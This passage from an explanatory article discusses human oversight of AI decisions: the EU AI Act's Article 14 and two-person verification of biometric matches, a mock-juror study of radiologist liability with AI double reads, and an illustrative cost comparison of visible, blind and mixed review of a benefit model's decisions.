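People and AI can also divide a task. For example, the AI might search records while a person interprets them. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 review assigned separate parts to people and AI in advance. On average, they showed a small gain over whichever of the two did better alone (g = 0.22), but this could easily have been due to chance. *AutoAnalysis* found better results where people and AI divided the work, compared with both people alone and the better of the two. The researchers call this analysis exploratory because those experiments may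 have differed in other ways.

### What "separately verified" means in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, education and credit scoring. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to keep in mind the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output.

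The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons", who must be qualified and authorised to do so. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

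These rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for this group of high-risk systems, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published in July 2026, amended the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the new start date as 2 December 2027.

The Act does not say whether "separately" means that neither person may know the other's verdict. Recital 73, which explains the purpose of the rule, says that one of the two people may be the person operating the system. That person will normally have seen the match already. The recital adds that automatically recording the separate verifications in the system's logs could be enough.

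The most natural reading is that each person must do their own check, which may be blind but need not be. Both people could then see the software's match and its similarity score, and the second could know that the first had agreed. The examiners who endorsed the false match to Brandon Mayfield worked in much this way. A stricter organisation could show each person the match among similar faces, as in a fair police lineup, and withhold the score and the other person's verdict.

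In its draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI (2026), the European Commission promises further guidelines on how to meet the requirements. These may settle the question, but they will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the requirements authoritatively. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist could confirm that the log contains two names, but an experiment with known false matches would show whether the second person catches errors the first missed.

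### How jurors judge a second read

Fear of lawsuits may give hospitals another reason to have radiologists read a scan before seeing the AI's answer. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports an experiment in which 282 adults acted as jurors in an invented case. In the case, a radiologist missed a patient's brain bleed although an AI had flagged the scan as abnormal. The patient then received a drug that worsened the bleeding, and suffered permanent brain damage.

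The researchers randomly assigned each juror to one of two versions of the case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing that the AI had flagged it, and 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then with it, reaching the same wrong conclusion both times, and 52.9% sided with the patient. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the same result. The 52.9% figure was close to the rate in cases where the radiologist had used no AI.

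The experiment measured only blame, since the radiologist made the same mistake in both versions. Jurors may have thought that two readings showed more care. A hospital could get some of this legal benefit even if its radiologists hurried through the first reading, so the result does not show that the procedure protects patients, or how jurors would react if the AI had missed the bleed too. Bernstein, the study's lead author, told AJMC (2026) that reading scans twice would take longer, and that practices would have to weigh the extra time against the lower liability.

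### Choosing a procedure for benefit claims

Suppose a public office uses a model to decide whether 10,000 people a year qualify for a benefit. The model is wrong on 5% of the claims, or 500. The office requires a person to review every decision, and it is considering three procedures:

- **Visible review:** the reviewer sees the model's decision and approves or rejects it, which takes 3 minutes. Reviewers reject 40% of wrong decisions and 2% of right ones.
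- **Blind review:** the reviewer decides the claim without seeing the model's decision, which takes 8 minutes. Reviewers disagree with 70% of wrong decisions and 8% of right ones.
- **Mixed review:** reviewers work blind on the 2,000 claims where the model is least confident, which contain half its errors, and see the model's decision on the rest.

In each procedure, a specialist spends 15 minutes on every disagreement. In this simplified example, the specialist is always right and the rates above are the same for all claims.

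| Illustrative figures | Visible | Mixed | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of review | 500 | 667 | 1,333 |
| Disagreements | 390 | 570 | 1,110 |
| Hours spent on disagreements | 98 | 143 | 278 |
| Total hours | 598 | 809 | 1,611 |
| Errors that remain | 300 | 225 | 150 |

An approval has a likelihood ratio of 1.6 under visible review (98% divided by 60%) and 3.1 under blind review (92% divided by 30%). One in every 32 approved decisions is wrong under visible review, compared with one in every 59 under blind review.

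If staff time costs £40 an hour, moving from visible to mixed review costs about £113 for each additional error prevented, and moving from mixed to fully blind review costs about £428 for each. The office should therefore choose visible review if an uncorrected error costs less than £113 on average, mixed review if it costs between £113 and £428, and blind review if it costs more. This cost should include the harm to a person who wrongly loses a benefit, which may be much larger than the office's own expense.

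Blind review helps less if reviewers miss errors mainly because they rely on the same incomplete records as the model. Suppose blind reviewers would catch only 45% of the model's errors instead of 70%. Fully blind review would then prevent 25 more errors than visible review, at a cost of about £1,570 for each additional error prevented. The office would probably do better to spend the money on getting records from employers or calling claimants.

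The office can find out which situation it is in by running a pilot that compares the share of the model's past errors reviewers catch when they can see its decisions with the share they catch when they can't. If the true correction rates are 40% and 70%, testing about 42 errors under each procedure gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the model is wrong on 5% of claims, the office would need to establish the correct answer for about 840 claims to find 42 errors.
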